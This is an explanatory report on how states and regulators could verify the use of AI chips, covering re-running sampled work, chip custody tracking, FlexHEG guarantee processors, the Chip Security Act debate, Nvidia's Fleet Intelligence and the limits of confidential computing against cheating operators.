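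Outside devices can also test what is in a machine's memory. The verifier fills the memory with random numbers, then asks for a randomly chosen few of them back within a short deadline. If the prover has kept a forbidden model in memory, some of the numbers won't fit and the prover has to fetch them from elsewhere. A server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a network probe detected this difference. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours, so verifiers couldn't run the test often. Amodo has begun experiments on wiping memory this way.

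### Re-running a sample

Tapped records and power readings are much more useful if the verifier can test whether declared work really happened. For training, Petrie and Aarne describe a method that Shavit proposed, in which the chips' memory is the evidence. A version using checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, would go like this:

1. The prover saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and gives the verifier its hash.
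2. After training, the verifier picks some of the intervals at random.
3. For each one, the prover supplies the starting checkpoint, the training data and the code to the trusted cluster.
4. The cluster repeats that part of the training and compares its result with the next checkpoint.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 30 of them. This takes 3% of the original computing and has a 96% chance of catching a prover who falsified a tenth of the intervals. If the prover falsified only one interval, the chance is 3%. Repeating the work also can't show that the data was what the prover said it was. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still need tests to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

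For inference, the cluster feeds a recorded request into the declared model and compares the answers. A rigged computer could cheat by repeating the prover's claimed answer. To prevent this, Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* places one tap at the prover's servers and another at the computer that repeats the work. The second tap passes on only the inputs and does the comparison itself, so the computer never receives the claimed answer.

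An honest re-run can still give a slightly different result, because computers round numbers after each step. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of circuits, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. A tiny difference can change which word a language model picks next, and every later word may then change too.

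If the verifier accepts any answer that is close enough, the prover can hide data in its answers. Each time the declared model could plausibly have produced either of two words, the prover can send one hidden bit by choosing between them. If this happened once in 100 words and each of the 17 billion daily requests produced 1,000 words, the fleet could leak about 21 gigabytes a day. Statistical tests can reduce that amount, and requiring exact reproduction would eliminate it.

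Cankaya's overview argues that exact reproduction is practical for inference if the prover records five things:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the prover divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya reproduced the arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, in a software emulator. The trusted cluster therefore may not need the same kind of chip as the prover, though the emulator is a slow proof of concept.

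A reader of the draft objected that exact reproduction depends on every part of the software, so any update could break it. Cankaya replied that several widely used inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that AI developers want this anyway because it makes training more stable. The reader accepted the point for inference but not for training. Cankaya also thinks it makes sense to start with inference and to audit finished models until methods for training are ready.

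The same critic raised a problem with false alarms that Cankaya's draft doesn't solve. If a verifier checks 10,000 records a day and 0.1% fail for innocent reasons, it will get ten false alarms a day. A prover who cheats only occasionally could blame each failure on a faulty machine. Cankaya proposes that the parties measure the normal error rate before they begin and agree on steps for investigating failures, but leaves those steps for later work.

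### Following chips from the factory

Cankaya's overview leaves out hidden data centres. The main off-chip way to find them, proposed by Baker and colleagues, is to track random samples of chips from the factory onwards. Each sampled chip would have a custody record of every sale, move and repair until its destruction.

The arithmetic is the same as for tapped records. Suppose factories have made a million chips and a state has moved 10,000 of them, or 1%, to a hidden data centre. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random from the factories' records and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the state can't produce at its declared site. The state mustn't learn beforehand which chips are in the sample, because it could then keep those in place and divert others.

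Inspectors also have to see chips that the owner reports as broken, since falsely reporting a failure would be an easy way to remove a working chip from the records. They need to confirm, too, that each chip is the one in the record. A serial number on the casing isn't enough, given the replica servers in the Super Micro case. Inspectors could check a digital signature from the chip, but that would rely on the chip's own security. To avoid relying on that security, they would have to open some of the boxes and compare the chips inside with measurements or photographs from the factory.

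Advanced chips come from so few factories that watching their output is much easier than searching a country for hidden data centres. But this method misses chips from any factory the verifier doesn't know about. It can cover chips sold before the agreement only if the manufacturers' sales records are reliable, and the records for smuggled chips are likely to be false.

### A checking processor beside each accelerator

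The main objection to all these methods is that the verifier still has to infer what the chips did, and a forbidden job may look much like a permitted one. FlexHEG is meant to reduce the need for inference by putting the checking processor as close to the accelerator as possible.

Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple set out the idea in a three-part 2025 report. In the version Petrie and Aarne recommend, a guarantee processor and one or more accelerators sit in a sealed enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves an accelerator must pass through a component called the interlock, which gives the guarantee processor access to the data so that it can check the traffic and, if necessary, stop it. An enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for checking past work, but a guarantee about future work also requires the enclosure to permanently disable the accelerator when somebody breaks in.

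Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for an interlock is the network interface controller, the card that connects an accelerator to the wider cluster. Data centre owners can already replace this card, as Amazon does in some of Nvidia's racks. Current cards can handle 100 gigabytes per second, encrypt data as it passes, and read the accelerator's memory directly. However, chips in the same rack usually exchange data over faster links that bypass the card. The enclosure would have to contain all the chips on those links, or the links would need another interlock.

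Before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor creates a new encryption key for its outgoing data and shares the key only with the declared recipients. An accelerator outside the group may receive the data but can't read it. In one version, the guarantee processors also have to ask an outside authority for approval, so the authority learns the size of every cluster.

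Encrypting the data takes about 75 operations per byte. For the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100 can exchange with its neighbours, this comes to roughly 3% of the chip's own computing power:

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.034

One use for this system is to count the operations that went into a model, even if they took place on many accelerators. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that has contributed to its data. When an accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log. The receiving interlock compares the two logs and keeps the higher number for each accelerator. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back:

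| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The log at A now correctly adds up to 3,000. If each interlock had kept only a running total, the one at A would have added the 3,000 from B to its own 2,000 and reported 5,000. A log covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

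An operator might try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore have the interlock record a hash of any data from outside. The operator could use the data only after an auditor had inspected it or a waiting period had passed. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, chaining ten runs together to reach 10²⁷ would take more than two years.

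The interlock still needs a count of the operations its own accelerator performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the chip's built-in counters, examining the instructions sent to it, or estimating the count from its power use. The first option requires trusting the counters to be accurate, and the last again means inferring the computation from indirect evidence. FlexHEG therefore gives verifiers a much better view of what passes between accelerators, but they still have to rely partly on trust or estimation for what happens inside each one.

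Rules about the kind of work would require more detail. Petrie and Aarne recommend that the software declare each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two particular blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor would then recompute a random part of the result. Ideally, it would be powerful enough to check one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The declarations would amount to about 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, or a gigabyte per second for a cluster of 100,000. No single guarantee processor could store all of that for long, so the processors would have to share the analysis.

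The rules on the device will have to change as developers find new ways to train models. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the approved parties had signed it, and major changes could require more signatures than small ones. An update could also change who has to approve the next one. Dividing power among the key holders is the same problem here as with on-chip licences.

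Owners might decline to install stricter rules. This is harmless if the device only issues certificates, since each certificate identifies the rules that the device checked. If the rules are meant to be binding, the accelerator needs an expiring licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version. With three-month licences, an owner could delay an update by up to three months. Petrie and Aarne also consider a fallback version that nobody could revoke, so that owners could always use their chips at reduced speed. However, nobody could repair a security flaw in that version without the owners' cooperation.

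Most of FlexHEG existed only as a design when Petrie and Aarne published their report in April 2025. They estimated how much work the missing parts would take:

| Missing part | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure for AI servers | 2–10 person-years |
| Open-source guarantee processor | 10–40 person-years, after 2–4 spent studying existing cards |
| Verified log of operations | About 24 person-years |
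| Software that checks the log against the rules | 4 person-years for simple rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

They estimate that a major development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. If the parts were easy to add to existing servers, deployment could happen within two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait for accelerator companies to build them into new products, and FlexHEG would lose much of its advantage over on-chip features. Even the network card would require the cooperation of large cloud companies, whose own systems for managing and encrypting traffic would be costly to replace. Someone would also have to stop operators from diverting accelerators before the guarantee processors were attached, and custody records could help with this too.

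### One shared data centre for private tests

Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which states would install narrow-purpose verification devices in their ordinary data centres and create one shared data centre, verified by both sides, that could run computations without revealing private data. The devices could record evidence of what the chips did, and the shared centre could then re-run samples or test a declared model.

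Doing the evaluation in a shared centre confines the hardest security problem to one building. The devices in ordinary data centres can be simple because they don't have to evaluate anything. The two sides can spend much more on inspecting and guarding the shared centre than they could afford to at every site.

The disadvantage is that model weights and customer data have to reach the shared centre, at least in encrypted form. Cankaya would prefer to put the testing computers inside each of the prover's facilities, so that nothing confidential leaves. But the verifier controls some of these computers, and they process the prover's secrets. Even a very slow leak from one could be serious, and with a set in every facility, a leak could occur in many more places. Which arrangement is safer probably depends on how many facilities an agreement covers and whether the two sides can agree on a secure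 way to move the data.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and include rapid improvements in algorithms and the use of AI by militaries and intelligence agencies for secret work. For AI in weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even after those five years, because the devices move around and states are reluctant to let a rival examine them.

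## Why suppliers, buyers and governments distrust one another

Both on-chip and off-chip checks require either the owner's consent or a government that can impose them. US chip companies have opposed a law on location checks since 2025, even though these are the simplest checks and would be cheap. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether anyone could track its chips. Some of the objections are technical, but most concern who would control the checks and what else they might do.

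### Who fears what

The US government fears that exported chips will reach China's armed forces. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and its chairman, Brian Mast, gave this fear as the reason for the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Six days earlier, the bill's two lead sponsors had asked the Commerce Secretary to start applying parts of it without waiting for Congress. Senator Tom Cotton's office linked the request to the Super Micro indictments (*Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026).

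Officials also have reason to doubt the seller's account of where its chips go. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. Transformer contrasts this with a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. By October 2026 Nvidia was calling the known diversion insignificant, according to an Infobae article based on MIT Technology Review's reporting.

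Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, over suspected diversion, and that the research group C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had counted all its GPUs there. He may be right, but a government that accepts his count is relying on a company that profits from the sales.

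A foreign buyer has to trust that neither the chip's maker nor the maker's government will use a firmware update to copy the buyer's data or switch off its chips. The buyer can't replace the firmware because the maker normally controls secure boot. The buyer could also lose its supply of new chips. In 2025 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, TRT World reported. A year later Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 in China, according to Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg.

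The buyer's government fears that depending on US chips will give Washington power over its economy or its armed forces. CSIS compares AI chips with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because the jet's software gives the US control over it. China has gone further and used US export controls to justify investing heavily in its own chip companies, such as Biren and Moore Threads.

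Chipmakers fear that customers will leave. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. CSIS thinks European and Israeli companies could win customers just by offering chips without American monitoring. Chipmakers also worry that any feature that contacts an outside server gives attackers another way in.

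A feature that reassures one party can therefore alarm another:

| Feature | Who gains confidence | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip signs a reply that shows roughly where it is | Supplier's government, which can spot diverted chips | Buyer, who can't see what else the chip might do |
| Software reports how hard each chip is working | Operator, who can find faults | Operator with secrets, since an outsider might work out what it is running |
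| Maker can switch off the chip remotely | Supplier's government, which can disable smuggled chips | Buyer and its government; chipmaker, which may lose sales |
| Only the maker can change the firmware | Supplier's government, because smugglers can't remove a check | Buyer, because the maker can add a feature later |
| Owner can change the firmware | Buyer, who can replace code it distrusts | Supplier's government, because smugglers can do the same |

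Control of the firmware is probably the hardest of these to settle, since a chip can't tell an honest owner from a smuggler.

### The H20 and the case against kill switches

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market. CSIS reports that in July 2025, a few weeks after Washington lifted its restriction on the chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks", citing claims by American experts. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes concerns about "tracking and positioning". According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, the regulator also accused Nvidia of building in kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely.

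The experts' claims about tracking had some basis. James Petrie, who designed the off-switch made of thousands of security blocks, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the key needed for location checks is already in its processors. American supporters of location checks cite that key to show that a legal requirement would be cheap to meet, while a Chinese regulator can cite it as evidence that chips already on sale could report their location. But the key only lets a chip prove its identity, and it is not evidence of a kill switch.

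Nvidia replied about a week later, in English and Chinese, with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which said that its GPUs contain none of the three and never should. Anyone who steals the means to use a kill switch, or finds a flaw in it, could disable every chip that has one, and Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in AI data centres. Nvidia objected to creating a flaw on purpose, noting that governments and companies had hurried to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws when researchers discovered them in ordinary processors.

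Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip, which lost users' confidence after researchers found flaws that could let attackers tamper with the system. Some advocates of kill switches compare them to the function that finds or wipes a lost phone. Nvidia answered that phone owners choose to use that software, whereas a chip's owner couldn't remove a switch built into its circuits.

This is a strong argument against a hardwired off-switch, although Petrie's design tries to avoid the single point of failure. It is much weaker against location checks, which, as Transformer points out, need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the Chip Security Act, also argues that a location check differs fundamentally from the Clipper chip's backdoor because it decrypts nothing. Transformer explains Nvidia's position by its commercial interests, since Nvidia loses sales if foreign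 customers distrust American chips, whether they suspect tracking or a kill switch.

Nvidia's denial that its chips had backdoors couldn't settle the dispute, because a company hiding one would have said the same. The accusation suited the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, but it may still have been sincere.

### Software that customers could decline

By December 2025 Nvidia had developed its own location software. TRT World reported that the company had demonstrated it privately and planned to offer it as an optional update. The software used the chips' confidential-computing features and estimated their location from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling.

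Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on each server that reads measurements from the GPUs and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so reports about them probably depend more on the honesty of whoever runs the server.

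Nvidia made several choices about its monitoring software that should reassure buyers. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers install and manage the software themselves, can audit its code, and run no risk of it disabling a chip. But those choices made the software weak against smugglers, who Jacobs says could decline to use it.

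Honest customers might also have reasons to decline. Besides location, Fleet Intelligence collects data on power, heat, how busy the chips are, and traffic to memory and between chips. This data helps operators find faults, but Hausenloy and Li's demonstration suggests that sending it to Nvidia may also reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. Accounts differ on how much Nvidia sees. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can see when chips turn up in forbidden regions, while Tom's Hardware reports that the company doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. A tool built only for export control could leave out the performance data.

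### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and legislators have since softened it. CSIS describes an early version that would have required location checks within 180 days. The Commerce Department would then have studied more intrusive features, such as throttling (slowing a chip down), and could have made them compulsory within two years.

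A revision from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline for location checks to a year. It also listed methods that would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certificates from a company with its headquarters in the United States, if Commerce accepts that the company keeps secure control of the chips
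- location checks that time a chip's reply to a trusted server
- other methods that Commerce finds reliable enough

Only an American company or its subsidiary could use the certificates. A foreign cloud company might therefore face audits or timed checks, while an American competitor in the same city could sign a declaration instead.

The July draft also required anyone with an export licence to report credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user, or been tampered with. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip. The CAIS Action Fund emphasizes that companies, rather than the government, would prove where their chips are. That is true of the routine checks, but a foreign buyer might still dislike appearing in a US government register.

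By March 2026 the bill's central requirement had narrowed. The text that Rehman quotes calls for a mechanism to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". A June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) has nearly the same wording. For a chip in a Singapore data centre, a verifier would need to show only that it isn't in China, and locating it to within 900 kilometres is enough for that.

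The bill would not give anyone the power to disable a chip. If BIS located a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen, it could investigate the seller, but the chip would keep working. Under a clause in the July draft, nothing in the act directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that stops a chip from working outside a set area), or location hardware on the chip. Supporters describe this clause as a ban on backdoors, but it doesn't forbid any of these features.

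The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, publicly opposed the bill on 3 March 2026. It objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that such mandates could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). That description fits timed location checks better than the bill as a whole, since audits are neither new nor on the chip. But Commerce would decide which methods to accept, so chipmakers can't be sure that audits will remain an option.

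Opponents also argue that the checks wouldn't work. CSIS reports the criticism that smugglers could fool location checks with proxies or artificial delays. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* replies that extra delay would itself be a warning sign, which is right as long as nobody has stolen the chip's key. A more serious objection from CSIS is that a chip's failure to respond is weak evidence of smuggling, because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and some data centres have no internet connection. The CAIS Action Fund answers that audits could cover the offline data centres.

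Rehman points out that the bill asks for "periodic" audit visits, which needn't be random or at short notice. An operator who knew the date could bring chips back for the inspection or set out replicas.

Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that Congress should give BIS more money and staff instead of making companies track chips. Congress could do both, since IAPS suggests that location data would help investigators decide where to look. The bill itself would add few staff. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, to write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Companies would presumably have to pay for most of the audits.

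According to MIT Technology Review, as retold by Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that having chips signal their location was the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review also considers this method harder to evade than inspections or sworn statements. If both judgements are right, the method most attractive to the government is also the one that most worries the chip industry.

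### From an offer to an obligation

In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of the industry's view. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply. According to Infobae's retelling, they said roughly "sure, we can do it" in technical talks but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed the account and didn't respond to requests for comment.

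Even if Foster is right, Nvidia and the SIA may not have contradicted each other. A company can know how to build a location check for cooperative customers without knowing how well it would work against smugglers. It is also unclear which of the permitted methods Nvidia's representatives had in mind.

Nvidia was already pressing some customers to use Fleet Intelligence. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in South-East Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so a company that refused would miss out on both.

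On 30 November, three days before Huang appeared at a public Senate hearing, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, these companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they held, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery.

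The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but the estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is roughly four times as large, and smugglers are the least likely to enrol. The requirement may still help, because a neocloud that refuses will attract attention. However, TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalize violations. TecnoAndroid adds that the company gave no start date and didn't explain how auditors would confirm a location.

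The announcement also weakened Nvidia's argument about consent. In 2025 Nvidia had defended optional software that users control, but Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for many foreign neoclouds. The software still can't disable a chip, which is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches.

Eastland reported that same week, on 4 December, that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports to China. Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval they needed, had agreed the day before. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with legislators in November without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Beijing has repeatedly accused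 Congress of weaponising trade and technology with the three measures.

### What a buyer can confirm

Supporters of location checks can argue that the checks require very little. The chip only has to sign a random number and, as the Heritage Foundation points out, no customer data needs to leave the data centre. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that honest owners could also use the results to show that they haven't passed chips on to a banned user. The July 2025 draft expressed hope that reliable checks would lead to larger and faster shipments to more countries.

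An owner can limit how much data such a check could leak, even without trusting the chip. The replies pass through an ordinary processor, which the owner can use to restrict their size and number. Suppose each of 10,000 chips sends 20 replies a day, of 100 bytes each. Even if every byte carried stolen data, a terabyte of model weights would take about 137 years to leak. However, an encryption key is small enough to fit in a single reply, so the owner would still have to keep important keys away from the chip.

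A hidden off-switch is harder to rule out, because one short message would be enough to trigger it. The random number sent to the chip in a location check could hide that message, since the buyer can't tell a genuine random number from a secret command. The buyer could mix in a random number of its own, so that nobody else could choose exactly what reached the chip. But a command might also arrive in a firmware update, or a hidden circuit might stop the chip on a preset date. To be certain that there was no off-switch, the buyer would have to search billions of transistors for a deliberately hidden circuit.

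The buyer's strongest argument is that even if a location check is harmless, the buyer can't easily confirm that the chip does nothing else. Refusing the check wouldn't solve this problem, because a maker willing to hide an off-switch could put one in any chip. The check mainly adds a legal precedent and a connection that has to stay open.

The precedent set by location checks may matter more. Foster has said he will propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This would probably require new features on the chips. Still, buyers have good reason to see location checks as a first step towards remote control, since some supporters of the checks, including Foster and IAPS, have suggested this.

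### When the chip is Chinese

Under a treaty, these fears would also run in the other direction. Suppose an American verifier had to check a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips. Attestations from those chips would depend on keys that Huawei had installed and firmware that Huawei had signed. The verifier would have to worry that Huawei had kept copies of the keys, or had given Beijing firmware that hid forbidden work. What each side feared would depend on who had made the chip and who was operating it:

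| Chip | Data centre | Main fear |
|---|---|---|
| American | In China | China fears spying and remote shutdown |
| Chinese | In China | The United States fears false reports |
| American | In the United States | China fears false reports |
| Chinese | In the United States | The United States fears spying and remote shutdown |

The last case is unlikely as long as American chips are better. The other three could all arise under one agreement, because Chinese data centres already use both American and Chinese chips. A root of trust that satisfied one government would then give the other reason to be suspicious.

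Huawei would have its own reasons to resist inspection. Close examination of its chips could reveal design secrets to American competitors, and might also show where the chips were made. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Inspectors looking for hidden circuits might find evidence of export control violations, so Huawei would want firm limits on how they could use what they found.

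The United States would also have less leverage over a Chinese company that uses Huawei chips. Nvidia can make a neocloud install Fleet Intelligence because the neocloud wants more Nvidia chips. The Chinese company depends on neither Nvidia nor a US export licence, so the United States could get checks on the company's chips only by offering something in return, most likely similar checks on American chips.

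## How secure today's accelerators are

A verifier that relies on a chip to report its location or enforce a licence has to trust security features that chipmakers built mainly to protect cloud customers. For verification, those features would also have to withstand attacks by the chip's own operator. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged, partly based on interviews with 18 unnamed experts, that the features in current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust enough. One of their criticisms is now out of date, but the others mostly still hold.

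### What the chips offer

A cloud company usually divides a computer into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer for one customer. The software that manages them, called the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that no software can read, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data.

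A GPU has its own memory, which the ordinary processor can't encrypt, so it needs matching features. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how they work on Nvidia's H100:

1. When the GPU starts, a root of trust on its die records a hash of the firmware.
2. The GPU signs this record with a key that belongs to that chip alone. A chain of certificates leads back to Nvidia, so an outsider can confirm that the key came from a genuine chip.
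3. A program in the confidential virtual machine collects the signed record from the GPU.
4. The processor and the GPU set up an encrypted link. Anyone watching the connection between them sees only scrambled data.
5. When a customer asks for proof, the virtual machine sends its own attestation together with the GPU's. The customer should hand over data only after checking both.

Other makers offer some of the same features:

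| Maker | Security features |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | Confidential computing, a key for each chip, attestation of firmware |
| Nvidia Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Attestation that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact, which Fleet Intelligence already uses |
| Google TPU | Protected areas for Google's private AI services |
| AMD | Confidential virtual machines on ordinary processors, with a security processor as root of trust |
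| Intel | Confidential virtual machines on ordinary processors, with an encrypted link to compatible GPUs |
| Huawei | A version of confidential computing, which it had built or announced by 2024 |

The AMD and Intel features are in the processors that sit beside AI chips. They matter to a verifier because those processors send the GPU its programs and data. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who controls the processor may be able to read that data without attacking the accelerator.

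### What an attestation leaves out

An attestation shows which software a machine loaded at startup. Settings can change what that software does without changing its hash, unless the hash also covers the settings. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this weakness when it audited WhatsApp's confidential AI service. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, includes the settings file in the attestation and starts each machine with a small program that enforces those settings. An attacker might also alter the software once it is running.

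A larger gap is that an attestation describes one virtual machine, while a treaty's verifier needs to know about the whole chip. An operator could run an approved model in one virtual machine and a forbidden model in another, and every attestation from the approved one would be true. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator diverted 1% of that computing, the hidden job would get 10¹⁷ operations a second and would reach 10²⁴ operations in under four months:

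10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

That total is the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

Operators can also leave confidential computing switched off. A cloud customer would take its data elsewhere, but a verifier would need a reliable record of when the feature was on. Baker and colleagues suggest that secure storage on the chip, or a count of the computing done, could reveal when it was off. All these gaps would remain even if nobody could break the chip's security.

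### When the operator is the attacker

Confidential computing already treats the cloud company as a possible attacker, but mainly as one that works through software, typically a system administrator who tries to read a customer's memory. Locked cages and security cameras help deter employees from opening the machine, but in verification, the company that owns the cages and cameras may be the one cheating.

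| | Cloud computing | Export control | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Administrator or another customer | Smuggler, or a buyer working with one | State, with help from its companies |
| Access to the chip | Mostly through software | Physical, for as long as needed | Physical, with national laboratories |
| Aim | Steal a customer's data | Hide where the chip is or who uses it | Hide forbidden work |

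Academic teams with physical access to the hardware have defeated protections of this kind. Vendors generally don't promise protection against such attacks, and Nvidia's public bug bounty programme, for example, excludes them. Features with this limit may satisfy a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but they don't help a verifier who can't trust them.

A cloud company normally wants to repair security flaws, because a leak would drive customers away, but an operator who wants to cheat would rather leave them unrepaired. The verifier can refuse attestations from old firmware, since the chip reports which version it is running. But this doesn't help if the operator has found a flaw that nobody else knows about.

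Several of the computer security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that verification involved unusual threats. Normally a user can rely on the chip's designer to check the design, or on the cloud company to guard the building. Under a treaty, the designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user might all be working for the same government.

Export control is easier because the verifier's government usually has less reason to suspect the chip's design. Smugglers also have less money and expertise than states, although their customers may include states.

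Commercial demand will probably produce only some of the security improvements that verification needs. Apple, Google and WhatsApp all use confidential computing to keep AI conversations private, so they have an incentive to find and fix its flaws. Gloria Z thinks verifiers could reuse much of that work, but expects companies to gain little from defending their products against the most determined attackers.

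### The criticisms of July 2025

Baker and colleagues were concerned that leading AI chips lacked a hardware security module, a region of the chip reserved for security tasks. Many of the experts they interviewed favoured such modules because a simple, single-purpose circuit is easier to secure. Nvidia's GPUs instead had a "GPU System Processor" with broader duties. However, Gloria Z describes a root of trust on the H100's die, so the uncertainty is how well Nvidia has separated it from the rest of the chip. The evidence Baker and colleagues cite on this dates from 2022, before Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, and someone would have to check each new design.

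Flaws reported in ordinary processors give this criticism some support. Intel (2026) says it built its security engines specifically to check firmware at start-up, while AMD's security processor has many other jobs. From 2023 to 2025, AMD reported 85 flaws in its root-of-trust firmware and Intel reported 12. But Intel is AMD's competitor and chose the comparison, and AMD's own staff found 72 of the 85, perhaps partly because they searched harder. A separate module doesn't guarantee security either. One expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every such module they obtained.

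Academics also told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. As evidence, the paper cites Intel's report that its own staff found all 21 hardware flaws discovered in its products in 2024. Bryant's *2024 Intel Product Security Report Released* presents the lack of outside discoveries as an achievement. Intel may have found the flaws before outside researchers could, or few outside researchers may have been looking. Independent teams with access to the designs could help show which explanation is right.

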